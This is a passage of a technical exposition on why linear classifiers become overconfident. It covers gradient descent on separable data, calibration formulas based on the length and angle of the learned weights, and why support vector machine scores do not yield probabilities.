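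The earlier data set has label 0 at positions 1 and 2 and label 1 at positions 4 and 7. The score x − 3 gives signed scores of 2, 1, 1 and 4, and an average loss of 0.19. Multiplying the score by ten lowers the loss to 0.00002. The cut stays at 3, but the probability of label 1 at position 3.5 rises from 0.62 to 0.99, even though there is no training example at 3.5. A fifth example with label 0 at position 5 would keep the multiplier from growing without limit. Its signed score is −2, so its loss rises with the multiplier, and the average loss over the five examples is lowest when the multiplier is about 0.59.

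Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights never converge when the data is separable. Adding a small multiple of a separator to any weights raises every signed score and lowers the loss, so the slope of the loss is never zero at finite weights. But gradient descent with small enough steps brings the slope toward zero. The weights must therefore grow without bound, and as they do, every signed score tends to infinity and the loss tends to zero.

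Some weights can diverge even when no classifier gets every example right. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) state the condition for a minimum in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*. If no feature is redundant, every nonzero set of weights must give at least one example a negative signed score. Suppose the bank adds a feature that is 1 for payments to one small shop and 0 for all others, and the training set has 12 payments to that shop, all legitimate. Raising the feature's weight lowers the loss on those 12 payments and doesn't affect the loss on the others, so the weight has no best value, even if frauds and legitimate payments overlap everywhere else. This can happen by chance. If 90% of the shop's payments are legitimate, all 12 in the training set will be legitimate 28% of the time.

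### An example with one weight

We can follow training from start to finish in a classifier with a single weight w, which gives label 1 the probability σ(wx). Suppose the input x is +1 or −1, equally often, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9 when x is +1 and 0.1 when x is −1. The correct weight is ln 9, or about 2.2, which gives exactly these probabilities.

Now suppose a small training set happens to contain no disagreements. With ten examples, this happens 35% of the time. Every signed score then equals w, and the training loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)). Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, with time t equal to the step size multiplied by the number of steps. It moves w at a speed equal to the downward slope of the loss:

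dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^w and integrating from w = 0 at t = 0 gives

w + e^w = t + 1.

For large t, the weight w is close to ln t. On new data, one label in ten disagrees with the sign, and the expected log loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.1w.

| Time t | Weight w | Confidence | Training loss | Expected loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.609 | 0.496 | 0.540 | 0.291 |
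| 10.2 | 2.20 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.467 | 0.090 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.691 | 0.099 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.921 | 0.100 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 1.382 | 0.100 |

The classifier's predicted probability passes the correct value shortly after t = 10, when the training loss is 0.105 and still falling. Nothing in the training set distinguishes this point from any other. By t = 1,000 the expected loss is about 0.69, and it soon exceeds 0.693, the loss from always predicting 0.5. The error rate stays at 10% throughout because any positive w gives the same decisions.

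ECE is already 0.099 at t = 1,000 and can't rise above the error rate of 0.1, and the probability error levels off at 0.01. But the expected loss has no upper limit, because each disagreement produces a loss of about w, and w keeps growing.

If one of the ten training labels had differed from the other nine, the training loss would have had its minimum at ln 9, and training for longer would have brought the classifier closer to the right answer.

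### Why the nearest points decide the direction

With many weights, the direction of growth matters too. Soudry and colleagues prove that on any separable data set, from any starting point and with any small enough fixed step size, gradient descent follows

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t).

Here t counts steps, and ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a signed score of at least 1. ŵ points in the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, and its length is 1 divided by the margin. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows no faster than ln ln t. The direction of the weights therefore converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, although margins appear in neither the loss nor the algorithm.

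Each step of gradient descent adds up the examples' features, with the sign reversed for label 0, after weighting each example by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is its margin. When m is large, this weight is close to e^(−m), so an example that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin has almost no influence on the step.

Suppose a fixed separator gives the nearest points signed scores of 1 and another point a signed score of 2. Multiplying the separator's weights by c makes these scores c and 2c, so the other point's factor is about e^(−c) times that of a nearest point. At c = 5, the other point counts for about 1/150 as much as one of the nearest points, and at c = 10, about 1/22,000 as much. As the weights grow, the steps come to depend only on the nearest points.

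These late steps eventually outweigh everything the weights contained before, including their starting values. The limiting direction is therefore a sum of the nearest points' features, each multiplied by a nonnegative number. The maximum-margin classifier is the only separator with this property. Intuitively, if one point were closer to the boundary than all the others, it would dominate the steps and push the boundary away until another point was equally close. In the data set with positions 1, 2, 4 and 7, the points at 2 and 4 determine the limiting boundary, and moving the last point from 7 to 700 would not change it.

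The growth is logarithmic because of the same factor. If the nearest points have signed scores of about ln t, each contributes about e^(−ln t) = 1/t to the step at time t, and steps of size 1/t add up to about ln t. If the scores grew faster, the steps would become too small to maintain that growth.

The theorem can also be used to estimate the probabilities roughly. Ignoring the bounded remainder, a new input as far from the boundary as the nearest training points has a score of magnitude about ln t after t steps. After 1,000 steps, this gives a confidence of about 0.999. An input twice as far away has twice the score, which gives a confidence of about 0.999999.

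Soudry and colleagues treat the constant b in the score as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, so b counts towards the length of the weight vector. The limiting boundary can therefore differ slightly from that of the usual maximum-margin classifier, which leaves b out of the length.

The direction of the weights converges very slowly. Its distance from the limit shrinks like 1/ln t over t steps, so halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for instance from 1,000 to 1,000,000. But most of the turning happens early. In *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, Bao (2026) simulated two data sets and found that the weights roughly lined up with the maximum-margin direction long before their length stopped changing noticeably, so later training affects the probabilities far more than the decisions.

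Other training methods may lead to a different separator. According to *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), later work found the same limiting direction for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step, and for gradient descent with momentum. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead maximizes a margin based on a different measure of distance. But any method that drives the training loss to zero makes the weights grow without limit, because the loss approaches zero only if every signed score approaches infinity.

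### The limit for noisy populations

In the one-weight example the classifier always makes the best decisions. Wu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that the probabilities also fail in any number of dimensions. They again assume normally distributed features and labels that follow a logistic model, with a true logit of finite variance. The theorem then covers any sequence of weights whose length tends to infinity and whose direction tends to a limit, as long as the scores in the limiting direction vary from input to input. For every such sequence,

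- the expected log loss tends to infinity, and
- the probability error stays above a positive constant in the limit.

Gradient descent meets these conditions if no example's features are a weighted sum of the other examples' features, because the examples are then separable whatever their labels, and the weights grow without bound in the maximum-margin direction.

The proof identifies a set of inputs whose probabilities the classifier is bound to get wrong. The set contains every input whose true logit is within ten standard deviations of zero, whose features are not unusually large, and which lies at least a small distance γ from the limiting boundary. These inputs make up a positive share of the population. Because their true logits are bounded, the true probability η(x) stays at least a fixed distance away from 0 and 1.

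Once the direction of the weights is close enough to its limit, every input in the set has a score with absolute value at least γ/2 times the length of the weights. As the length grows, the prediction approaches 0 or 1 while η(x) stays fixed. The squared gap between the prediction and η(x), multiplied by the set's share of the population, gives the positive constant. The log loss diverges because the label with predicted probability near 0 still occurs with at least some fixed probability, and each occurrence adds a loss of at least γ/2 times the length of the weights.

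The proof's constant is below 10⁻¹⁷ if the true logit has a standard deviation of 2. The lower bound from the previous section, the square of the Bayes error, is much more informative. With that standard deviation, the Bayes error is about 0.22, so the probability error is at least 0.049 in the limit. The ECE tends to the error rate of the limiting classifier, which is at least 0.22.

The argument uses the logistic model only to keep η(x) away from 0 and 1, and random label flips do the same. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) studies two overlapping normal clusters in which each label has a fixed chance of being flipped. In its simulations, with 972 examples, 3,888 features and a 10% chance of a flip, the weights diverge. The error rate also rises late in training, because the maximum-margin direction is not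 the best one.

### When a training set is separable

Everything so far depends on the training set being separable. According to Chardon and colleagues, a higher dimension makes this more likely because it gives a classifier more ways to fit the labels, and a stronger signal does too because it makes the labels agree more often with a linear rule.

Coin-flip labels isolate the effect of dimension, and for them Cover's count of separable labellings puts the threshold at two examples per feature. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Each labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because a tiny shift of that boundary puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension,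 so if N(n, d) is the number of labellings of n points in d dimensions,

N(n + 1, d) = N(n, d) + N(n, d − 1).

The count is 6 for three points in the plane and 2 for three points in one dimension, and these add up to the 8 labellings of four points mentioned earlier.

Suppose examples with coin-flip labels arrive one at a time until a classifier with d weights can no longer separate them. Cover (1964) showed in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* that the number of examples it can separate has the same distribution as the number of coin tosses needed to get d heads. The average is 2d, and the standard deviation is √(2d). A classifier with 500 weights can therefore separate about 1,000 randomly labeled examples, give or take 32. The threshold is sharp because this spread is small compared with the average. For exactly 1,000 examples, 450 weights are enough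 less than one time in a thousand, while 550 weights are almost always enough.

For normally distributed features, Candès and Sur also give a formula for how far the threshold falls when the labels depend on the features. If the two labels are equally common, the threshold in features per example is the smallest value, over all numbers a, of

average of max(aV − Z, 0)².

V is the true logit divided by its standard deviation, with its sign reversed if the label is 0, and Z is an independent standard normal variable. If there is no signal, aV − Z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + a². Positive values contribute half of its average square, or (1 + a²)/2, which reaches its minimum, Cover's one half, at a = 0. If the signal is very strong, V is almost always positive, so a large negative a makes the contribution from positive values almost zero. A few features are then enough to separate a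 large sample.

As an intermediate case, suppose the true logit has a standard deviation of 2. The formula then gives a threshold of about 0.34 features per example, so 1,000 examples with 400 features are very likely to be separable, even though the best classifier would get 22% of new labels wrong. Candès and Sur prove that the transition to separability occurs within a range of features per example whose width shrinks like 1/√n.

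Their formula describes large samples with a fixed signal strength. For finite samples, Chardon and colleagues found a simpler rule, which is less precise about the constants. With standardized features and labels that follow a logistic model, let R be the length of the true weights, taken to be at least about 1. As *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE* (2026) states the result, there is a constant C such that a finite best fit exists with probability at least 1 − e^(−k) if

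n ≥ C R (d + k),

for any k of at least 1. *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* (2026) notes that this order of growth is sharp, so the number of examples needed really is proportional to R times d. Doubling the strength of the signal doubles the number of examples needed to rule out separation, even though it makes the labels easier to predict.

Passing the threshold does not immediately make the probabilities accurate. If the data are nearly separable, the loss has a finite minimum, but Chardon and colleagues point out that the probabilities at that minimum are still close to 0 or 1.

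Separation also depends on each input having only one label. Koriyama and Bellec (2025), in *Phase transitions for the existence of unregularized M-estimators in single index models*, extend the threshold to other kinds of data, including data with several labels per input. With a single label, an input's loss keeps falling as its score moves in one direction. If the input has both labels, its loss rises when the score moves far in either direction, which keeps the score from growing without limit. Where η(x) = 0.9, ten labels for the same input would include both values about 65% of the time.

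### How far real training gets

Training is always finite, so the damage depends on how long it lasts. The signed scores of the nearest points grow logarithmically, so training ten times longer adds only about 2.3 to them. In the one-weight example, stopping at t = 1,000 instead of t = 1,000,000 halves both the logit and the expected loss but lowers ECE by only 0.001. Most of the calibration error appears earlier, between t = 10 and t = 100.

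Bao bounds the growth of the weights under gradient flow for a similar loss, e^(−m). If no input is longer than 1, the margin is γ and the weights start close to zero, the length of the weights at time t is between about ln(1 + γ²t) and ln(1 + γ²t)/γ². For a margin of 0.1 and t = 1,000,000, that is between 9 and 921. The bounds are far apart, but both grow logarithmically with t. Soudry and colleagues prove that the length eventually grows like (ln t)/γ, so a smaller margin leads to larger weights.

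Normalized gradient descent divides each step by the size of the gradient, so the steps do not shrink as the loss falls. In the one-weight example, the weight then grows linearly, as w = t, instead of logarithmically, as roughly ln t. It passes ln 9 at t = 2.2, and by t = 14 the classifier is as overconfident as ordinary gradient flow makes it at t = 1,000,000.

Soudry and colleagues observed slow weight growth in a neural network they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between 50 and 4,000 passes over the data, the measured length of the weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5, and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the log loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Over the last 2,000 passes, the error rate hardly changed, while the log loss rose by 0.17. Their linear theory predicts such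 a rise whenever the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies even one held-out example, because the loss on that example grows like ln t. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) notes that training a network also eventually makes every signed score on the training set positive, but nothing raises the negative scores of misclassified test examples.

Soudry and colleagues conclude that the rising loss does not mean the model is getting worse, since only the weights are growing. They advise developers to monitor the error rate instead, which is good advice for someone who needs only the labels. But the bank has to compare a probability with a threshold of 0.95, so for the bank the growing weights do make the model worse.

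*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) splits the growth of the gap between validation and training loss into a part from changes in the direction of the logits and a part from changes in their scale. In the one-weight example, the direction never changes, so the whole gap comes from scale.

*No Free Efficiency* (2026) cautions, however, that growing margins make confidence more extreme but do not by themselves imply worse calibration. Calibration worsens when confidence rises faster than accuracy. Before t = 10 in the example, the classifier is underconfident, so larger logits improve its probabilities. If the labels had no noise, the correct logit would be infinite, and the probabilities would keep improving as the logits grew.

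## The calibration error of a linear classifier in high dimensions

In the one-weight example, only the size of the weight could be wrong. A classifier with many features also has to learn a direction, which a finite, noisy sample never determines exactly. For normally distributed inputs, there is an exact formula for the calibration error, and it depends on the learned weights only through their length and their angle to the true weights.

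### Length and angle

Suppose the features are independent standard normal variables and the true probability is η(x) = g(w\*·x), where w\* is the vector of true weights. The link function g turns the true score w\*·x into a probability. If g is the sigmoid, the true score is the true logit. The classifier learns weights w and predicts g(w·x). Let L\* and L be the lengths of w\* and w, and let θ be the angle between them.

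Take all inputs with the same learned score s. They have the same coordinate z = s/L along the learned direction, which is their distance from the boundary in standard deviations. The true weights have a part of length L\* cos θ along this direction and a part of length L\* sin θ perpendicular to it. Because the features are normal, an input's coordinate along the perpendicular part is a standard normal variable Z that does not depend on z. So

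true score = L\* cos θ × z + L\* sin θ × Z.

Among inputs with the same prediction, the true score is therefore normal, with mean (L\* cos θ / L) × s and standard deviation L\* sin θ. The share of label 1 among them is

c = average over Z of g(L\* cos θ × s/L + L\* sin θ × Z),

and the calibration error at this prediction is g(s) − c. Bai and colleagues prove this formula for any weights w, however the classifier learned them.

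The length and the angle cause different kinds of calibration error. For an input at a given z, a larger L makes the prediction more extreme but does not change c. The angle does change c, because its cosine pulls the mean of the true score towards zero and its sine spreads the true scores out. The spread affects c because the link function flattens at high scores. If half the inputs have a true score one unit above the mean and half have one a unit below, the lower half loses more probability than the upper half gains.

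With a probit link, where g is the standard normal distribution function Φ, the average has a closed form. Φ(a + bZ) is the probability that another independent standard normal variable N is at most a + bZ, or equivalently that N − bZ is at most a. Since N − bZ is normal with variance 1 + b²,

average of Φ(a + bZ) = Φ(a / √(1 + b²)).

The share of label 1 at z is then Φ(kz), where k = L\* cos θ / √(1 + L\*² sin² θ). *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) derives the same expression for a classifier that uses the sigmoid while the labels follow a probit model.

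As an example, let the true weights have length 2 and let the cosine of the angle be 0.6. The true score then has mean 1.2z and standard deviation 1.6, which gives k = 1.2/√3.56 = 0.636. An input one standard deviation along the learned direction has an average true probability of Φ(0.636) = 0.738, whatever the length of the learned weights. The prediction for it, Φ(L), does depend on the length:

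| Learned length L | Prediction at z = 1 | Average true probability at z = 1 | ECE | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.618 | 0.738 | 0.088 | 0.111 |
| 0.636 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 0.070 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.738 | 0.172 | 0.136 |
| 5 | above 0.999 | 0.738 | 0.257 | 0.177 |
| infinite | 1 | 0.738 | 0.320 | 0.217 |

The average of Φ(Lz) over inputs with positive z is ½ + arctan(L)/π, and the case of negative z is symmetric. The ECE column is therefore (arctan L − arctan k)/π for L above k. As L grows, the ECE tends to ½ − arctan(k)/π = 0.320. This limit equals the classifier's error rate, which is the same in every row.

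Learning the correct length does not make the classifier calibrated. At L = 2 the classifier is as confident as the true model, but its direction is only roughly right, and its ECE is 0.172. Reducing L to 1.2 would make the learned score equal to the average true score, but the prediction at z = 1 would still be 0.885 instead of 0.738 because the true scores are spread around that average. Only L = 0.636 accounts for both the average and the spread.

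Even then the probability error is 0.101, compared with 0.148 for always predicting 0.5. The remaining error is all grouping loss. Inputs with the same learned score have different true probabilities, but they get the same predicted probability whatever the length of the weight vector. With the correct direction, an infinitely long weight vector would have an ECE of 0.148, the Bayes error of this population. The error in direction accounts for the rest of the 0.320 ECE.

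### Overconfidence with plentiful data

The formula holds for any learned weights, but using it requires the length and angle that training produces. Bai and colleagues determine these for logistic regression without a penalty. Their setting seems favorable to calibration because the labels follow a logistic model, so the classifier has the right form, and there are many more examples than features. The number of examples n and the number of features d grow together, with d/n approaching a small constant. Sur and Candès had already proved that the length and angle converge to fixed values in this limit.

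The result is that logistic regression is overconfident at every prediction between 0.5 and 1, and by symmetry at every prediction below 0.5. The calibration error at a prediction p = g(s) is approximately

(d/n) × [ s g′(s) (a + v/L\*²) − ½ g″(s) v ].

Here a × d/n is the fraction by which the learned weights are too long in the true direction, and v × d/n is the squared length of their part perpendicular to that direction. The g′ term arises because the true score is, on average, closer to zero than the learned score. The g″ term comes from averaging over the spread of true scores. For predictions above 0.5, the sigmoid curves downward, so g″ is negative and both terms add to the overconfidence.

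For true weights of length 1, a is about 1.05 and v is about 4.84. With 10,000 examples and 100 features, the learned weights have a length of about 1.034 and point about 12 degrees away from the true weights. A prediction of 0.75 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.736. The excess length and the angle each cause roughly half of this error.

The average error is also proportional to d/n when d/n is small. This is tighter than the bound of order √(d/n) on ECE that follows from taking the square root of the excess log loss. The result also gives the direction of the error. Classical theory keeps the number of features fixed while the sample grows, and predicts random errors of order 1/√n that are about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident. A systematic error of order d/n is negligible by comparison in that setting, but it becomes larger than the random error when the number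 of features grows in proportion to the sample.

Bai and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with 100 features and a true weight vector of length 1, using 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 or 400 examples. They needed no test set, because the formula gives the exact calibration error once the learned weights are known. In five runs per setting, logistic regression was overconfident at all four sample sizes, and more so with fewer examples. The theoretical curves nearly matched the simulated averages, although the theory describes the limit of infinitely many features.

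They also tried images, whose pixels are far from normally distributed. They trained a five-class logistic regression on 25,000 images from the first five classes of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 features each, and tested it on 5,000 others. It was overconfident, particularly at high confidence. This might have been because a linear model describes photographs poorly, so they replaced the true labels with random labels drawn from the fitted model's probabilities, which made the linear model exactly right. A classifier trained on these labels was even more overconfident. The test used only one data set, but it shows that the effect can occur without normally distributed inputs or a wrong model.

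A developer cannot detect the excess length from the training data. The calibration slope is the multiplier for the learned scores that minimizes the log loss on a given data set, and it is below 1 when the scores are too large. On the training set, the slope of an unpenalized fit is exactly 1, because the fit already minimizes the log loss there. Medical statisticians often correct such optimism with the bootstrap, which refits the model to resamples of the training data and measures how much worse each refit does on the original sample than on its resample. Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, prove that the correction can fail however many resamples one draws. When the features carry almost no signal and d/n is small, the corrected slope is near one half, but the slope on new patients is near zero. A resample contains only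 about 63% of the distinct patients, so the refit has more features per distinct patient than the original fit, and the original sample includes the patients used in the refit.

### A link that produces underconfidence

Estimation does not always produce overconfidence. In the approximation above, a link function that curves upward at a positive score makes the g″ term negative, which works towards underconfidence. Bai and colleagues prove that a link that curves downward at all positive scores, as the sigmoid and probit links do, gives overconfidence at every level if d/n is small enough. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, every smooth increasing link curves downward somewhere above zero, so no such link gives underconfidence at every level.

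To show that it can occur at some levels, they constructed a link very close to

g(s) = ½ + (s − sin s)/(4π) for s between −2π and 2π,

with the value 0 below this range and 1 above it. This curve is almost flat at zero and bends upward until s = π. The upward bend also makes the learned weights too short in the true direction, so a is negative. In simulations, the resulting classifier was underconfident for predictions between 0.5 and 0.51. The effect is weak and the link is artificial, so the example limits the theorem without giving developers a reason to expect underconfidence in practice.

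### On both sides of the separability threshold

Bai and colleagues analyze data with too many examples to be separable. Clarté and colleagues study logistic regression on both sides of the separability threshold. Their labels follow a probit model, in which the label is 1 when the true score plus normal noise is positive. The true score has standard deviation 1 and the noise has standard deviation τ, so the true weights have length 1/τ in the notation above. The example with length 2 is their case τ = 0.5.

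For τ = 2, where even the best classifier gets 35% of labels wrong, they find that the data are separable when there are fewer than about 2.4 examples per feature. If the labels were coin flips, this threshold would be Cover's value of 2, and the weak signal raises it slightly. They train with a penalty on the squared length of the weights and let the penalty shrink to zero. Below the threshold, the length then grows without bound, because the log loss has no minimum on separable data.

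In this regime, the calibration error at any fixed prediction p above 0.5 tends to p − 0.5. At p = 0.75, for instance, it tends to 0.25. This is because, when the weights are very long, an input receives a moderate prediction only if it lies almost exactly on the learned boundary. There, z is nearly zero, and the average true probability is one half whatever the angle.

The average error need not approach 0.5 as well, because hardly any inputs receive a prediction near a fixed p. In the example with cosine 0.6 and a learned length of 100, a prediction of 0.75 requires a score of 0.674 and therefore z = 0.0067, where the average true probability is 0.502. The error at this level is 0.248, but only 0.5% of inputs have a prediction between 0.25 and 0.75. About 97.5% of inputs have a prediction above 0.999 or below 0.001, and their average gap is about 0.315. These extreme predictions account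 for most of the ECE, which is 0.317, close to the error rate.

Above the threshold, the weights have a finite length, and the calibration error falls as examples are added. With 10 examples per feature and τ = 0.5, unpenalized logistic regression has an error rate of 0.174. The Bayes error is 0.148, so the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights must be about 0.955. The classifier is still overconfident, although its decisions are nearly the best the data allow.

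Clarté and colleagues measure this against the Bayes-optimal predictor, which averages the predictions of all possible weights, each weighted by its probability given the training data. Its error rate in the same setting is 0.173, only 0.001 lower. But its probabilities are exactly calibrated at every level, for any number of examples per feature, in the limit of many features. It achieves this by becoming less confident when it knows the direction less well. With q for the squared length of the averaged weights, on a scale where the true weights have squared length 1, its prediction is

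Φ(score / √(τ² + 1 − q)).

The term 1 − q is the variance of the true score among inputs with the same learned score, so uncertainty about the direction acts as additional label noise in the predictor. With little data, q is close to 0 and the predictions stay near one half. Computing these predictions requires the noise level and the distribution of the true weights, which a developer usually does not know.

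Among inputs to which logistic regression assigns a probability of 0.75, the true probabilities and the Bayes-optimal predictions have the same average, but the true probabilities vary much more. Logistic regression's predictions are therefore closer to the Bayes-optimal predictions than to the true probabilities.

### A wrong link leaves an error that data cannot remove

When the classifier's link function is the true one, as Bai and colleagues assume, the calibration error vanishes as the number of examples per feature grows. Clarté and colleagues confirm this numerically for logistic labels. Between 10 and 10,000 examples per feature, the error at predictions of 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99 falls almost exactly in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

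If the labels follow a probit model instead, the sigmoid has slightly the wrong shape. For τ = 2, the error at 0.75 stops falling at about 0.0011. For τ = 0.5, logistic regression with unlimited data is calibrated at only one prediction above one half, about 0.937. It is overconfident below that level, where a prediction of 0.75 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.734, and underconfident above it, where a prediction of 0.99 corresponds to about 0.995. Here the angle is zero and the length is the best one available, so the error comes entirely from the shape of the link, and it is small because the two curves are similar. Clarté and colleagues expect some mismatch of this kind in real data, where nobody knows the true link.

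### Penalties for decisions and for probabilities

A penalty on the squared length of the weight vector reduces L directly, but it also changes the angle. As the penalty grows, logistic regression goes from overconfident to underconfident. With an extremely large penalty, the error at a fixed p above 0.5 tends to p − 1, because the weight vector is so short that only an input very far from the boundary could receive the prediction p, and its label would almost certainly be 1.

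Developers usually choose the penalty by checking performance on held-out data. Clarté and colleagues compare the penalty that minimizes the error rate with the one that minimizes log loss. For τ = 0.5, the resulting error rates differ by only about 0.0001, but the probabilities differ more. The penalty that minimizes log loss is larger, and in most settings it leaves the classifier less overconfident, or even slightly underconfident when examples are scarce. With many examples and noisy labels, the order reverses.

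Choosing the penalty by log loss instead of error rate improves calibration, but it does not necessarily improve the predictions for individual inputs. Among inputs with a prediction of 0.75, the Bayes-optimal probabilities average closer to 0.75 but vary more from input to input.

Berta and colleagues find a related conflict in a model with two clusters of inputs, where the penalty that minimizes the calibration error differs from the one that minimizes the refinement error. With normal inputs, the length-and-angle formula explains such a conflict. Rescaling the weights does not change which inputs share a prediction, so the refinement error depends only on the angle, while the calibration error also depends on the length. In one of their examples, choosing the penalty that minimizes the refinement error and then correcting the calibration lowers the log loss by 2%.

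Choosing the right penalty in the Bayesian sense does not solve the problem either. When Clarté and colleagues drew the true weights from a normal distribution and generated logistic labels, a penalty strength of 1 gave the most probable set of weights. The resulting classifier was overconfident and had a higher ECE than with either penalty chosen on held-out data. Predicting from a single set of weights, even the most probable one, ignores the remaining uncertainty about the true weights.

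### What depends on normal inputs

The argument uses the normality of the features to show that the true score is normal among inputs with the same learned score, and to calculate the length and angle that training produces. Independence between the features matters less, because one can transform correlated but jointly normal features into independent ones and measure the length and angle after the transformation.

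*Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis–Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* (Sterzinger, 2026) extends the calculations for normal inputs to any mean and covariance, and includes the constant b, which the models of Bai and Clarté leave out. The penalty replaces each label with a weighted average of the label and a prior guess at its probability, so a finite fit exists even on separable data. After a correction for the prior guess and the constant, the learned score is again the true logit plus independent normal noise. Sterzinger only outlines a proof for features that are not normal but have similarly light tails.

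The central limit theorem gives a reason to expect similar results for such features. Both scores are sums over many features, so they are approximately jointly normal if the features are independent and no small group of them dominates. Li and Sur (2025) sketch this argument without proving it in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*. They support it with two kinds of simulation, one with features that are +1 or −1 and one with uniformly distributed features. Their predictions, calibrated using an estimate of the angle, remained accurate in both cases.

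They also tested the formula on real inputs with simulated labels, so that they knew the true weights. They used the true angle because their estimator of it, which relies on assumptions about random matrices, was unstable on these data. On six data sets, including image features, text and gene sequences, the corrected classifiers had an ECE between 0.013 and 0.030, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 without the correction. The relation between angle and calibration thus seems to hold well outside the normal model, but the estimator of the angle is less robust.

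Park and Lee estimate the squared error and log loss that a fitted logistic model will have on new patients, using the single fit and no held-out data. They have proved results for some designs with binary, categorical or skewed features.

The approximation fails when a few non-normal features carry most of the signal. If the true score depends on a single yes-or-no feature, it takes only two values, and adding thousands of irrelevant features doesn't make it normal. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) gives an exact condition for a model in which a few underlying factors carry the information about the class. The trained classifier behaves as it would on normal data only if the random variation in those factors is normal, or if the slope of the loss is linear in the score, as with squared error. Log loss does not have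 a linear slope, so when the variation in the factors is not normal, the normal theory's numbers for logistic regression can be wrong even with very many features.

### Is overparameterization to blame?

Bai and colleagues use their result on logistic regression to challenge the common explanation that large models are overconfident because they memorize their training data. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) names the high capacity of modern neural networks as the general cause. Lane presents the logistic regression result alongside a finding by Minderer and colleagues that a network's structure matters more for calibration than its size, and that recent models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated.

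The theorem by Bai and colleagues shows that overparameterization is not necessary for overconfidence, because a correct model with 100 examples per parameter is overconfident too. Extra parameters still increase the error for a fixed number of examples, since the error in the theorem is proportional to d/n, the number of parameters per example. It is 0.014 in the case with 10,000 examples. A larger d/n increases both the excess length and the angle, and eventually makes the data separable. On separable data, continued training drives the ECE up to the full error rate.

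Having more parameters than examples does not by itself determine whether a classifier is miscalibrated. Noisy data can be separable even with fewer features than examples, and an overparameterized classifier with a suitable penalty need not have long weights. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, find that with a well-chosen penalty the calibration error rises and then falls as parameters are added, a curve resembling double descent. The number of parameters affects calibration through the length and angle of the weights, which also depend on training choices.

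## Support vector machines and boosting: margin scores read as probabilities

With unlimited data and the right model, the score of a logistic regression is the true logit. Support vector machines (SVMs) and boosting also produce a score whose sign is the decision. But only the sign of the ideal SVM score gives information about η(x), and the size of a boosting score depends largely on how long training lasted. Anyone who wants probabilities from these methods has to choose how to convert the scores, and that choice can make the same classifier overconfident or underconfident.

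### The hinge loss

An SVM minimizes the average hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared length of its weights. For an example with signed score m, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m). This loss is zero once m reaches 1, whereas log loss keeps falling as m grows. On separable data, the SVM's weights therefore stay finite as the penalty shrinks, and they approach ŵ, the maximum-margin vector whose direction gradient descent on log loss also converges to.

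Now take an input whose label is 1 with probability η. For a score s between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is

η(1 − s) + (1 − η)(1 + s) = 1 + (1 − 2η)s.

Between s = −1 and s = 1, the expected hinge loss is a straight line in s, so it is lowest at s = 1 if η, the probability of label 1, is above one half, and at s = −1 if η is below. Raising s past 1 only increases the expected loss, because the loss for label 1 is already zero while the loss for label 0 keeps growing. Inputs with η = 0.6 and η = 0.99 therefore have the same ideal score, 1, and no function of that score can give them different probabilities. The hinge loss is "classification-calibrated" in the sense of Bartlett and colleagues because the sign of its ideal score gives the more likely label, but that score does not determine η.

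More data can make this worse. *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2007) cites Ingo Steinwart's proof that a sufficiently flexible SVM approaches the ideal score as the training set grows, provided the penalty shrinks slowly enough. In the limit, the bank would see the same score of 1 for payments with η = 0.9, which it should refuse, and payments with η = 0.99, which it should approve. With a finite training set, the penalty usually keeps the score from jumping from −1 to 1, so the score still tends to rise with η.

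### Few training points or probabilities

The same flat stretch of the hinge loss also speeds up prediction. A nonlinear SVM computes the score of a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. A training example whose signed score is above 1 lies where the loss is flat, so its weight is zero and the classifier can discard it. The inputs with nonzero weight are called support vectors, and having fewer of them leaves fewer similarities to compute for each prediction.

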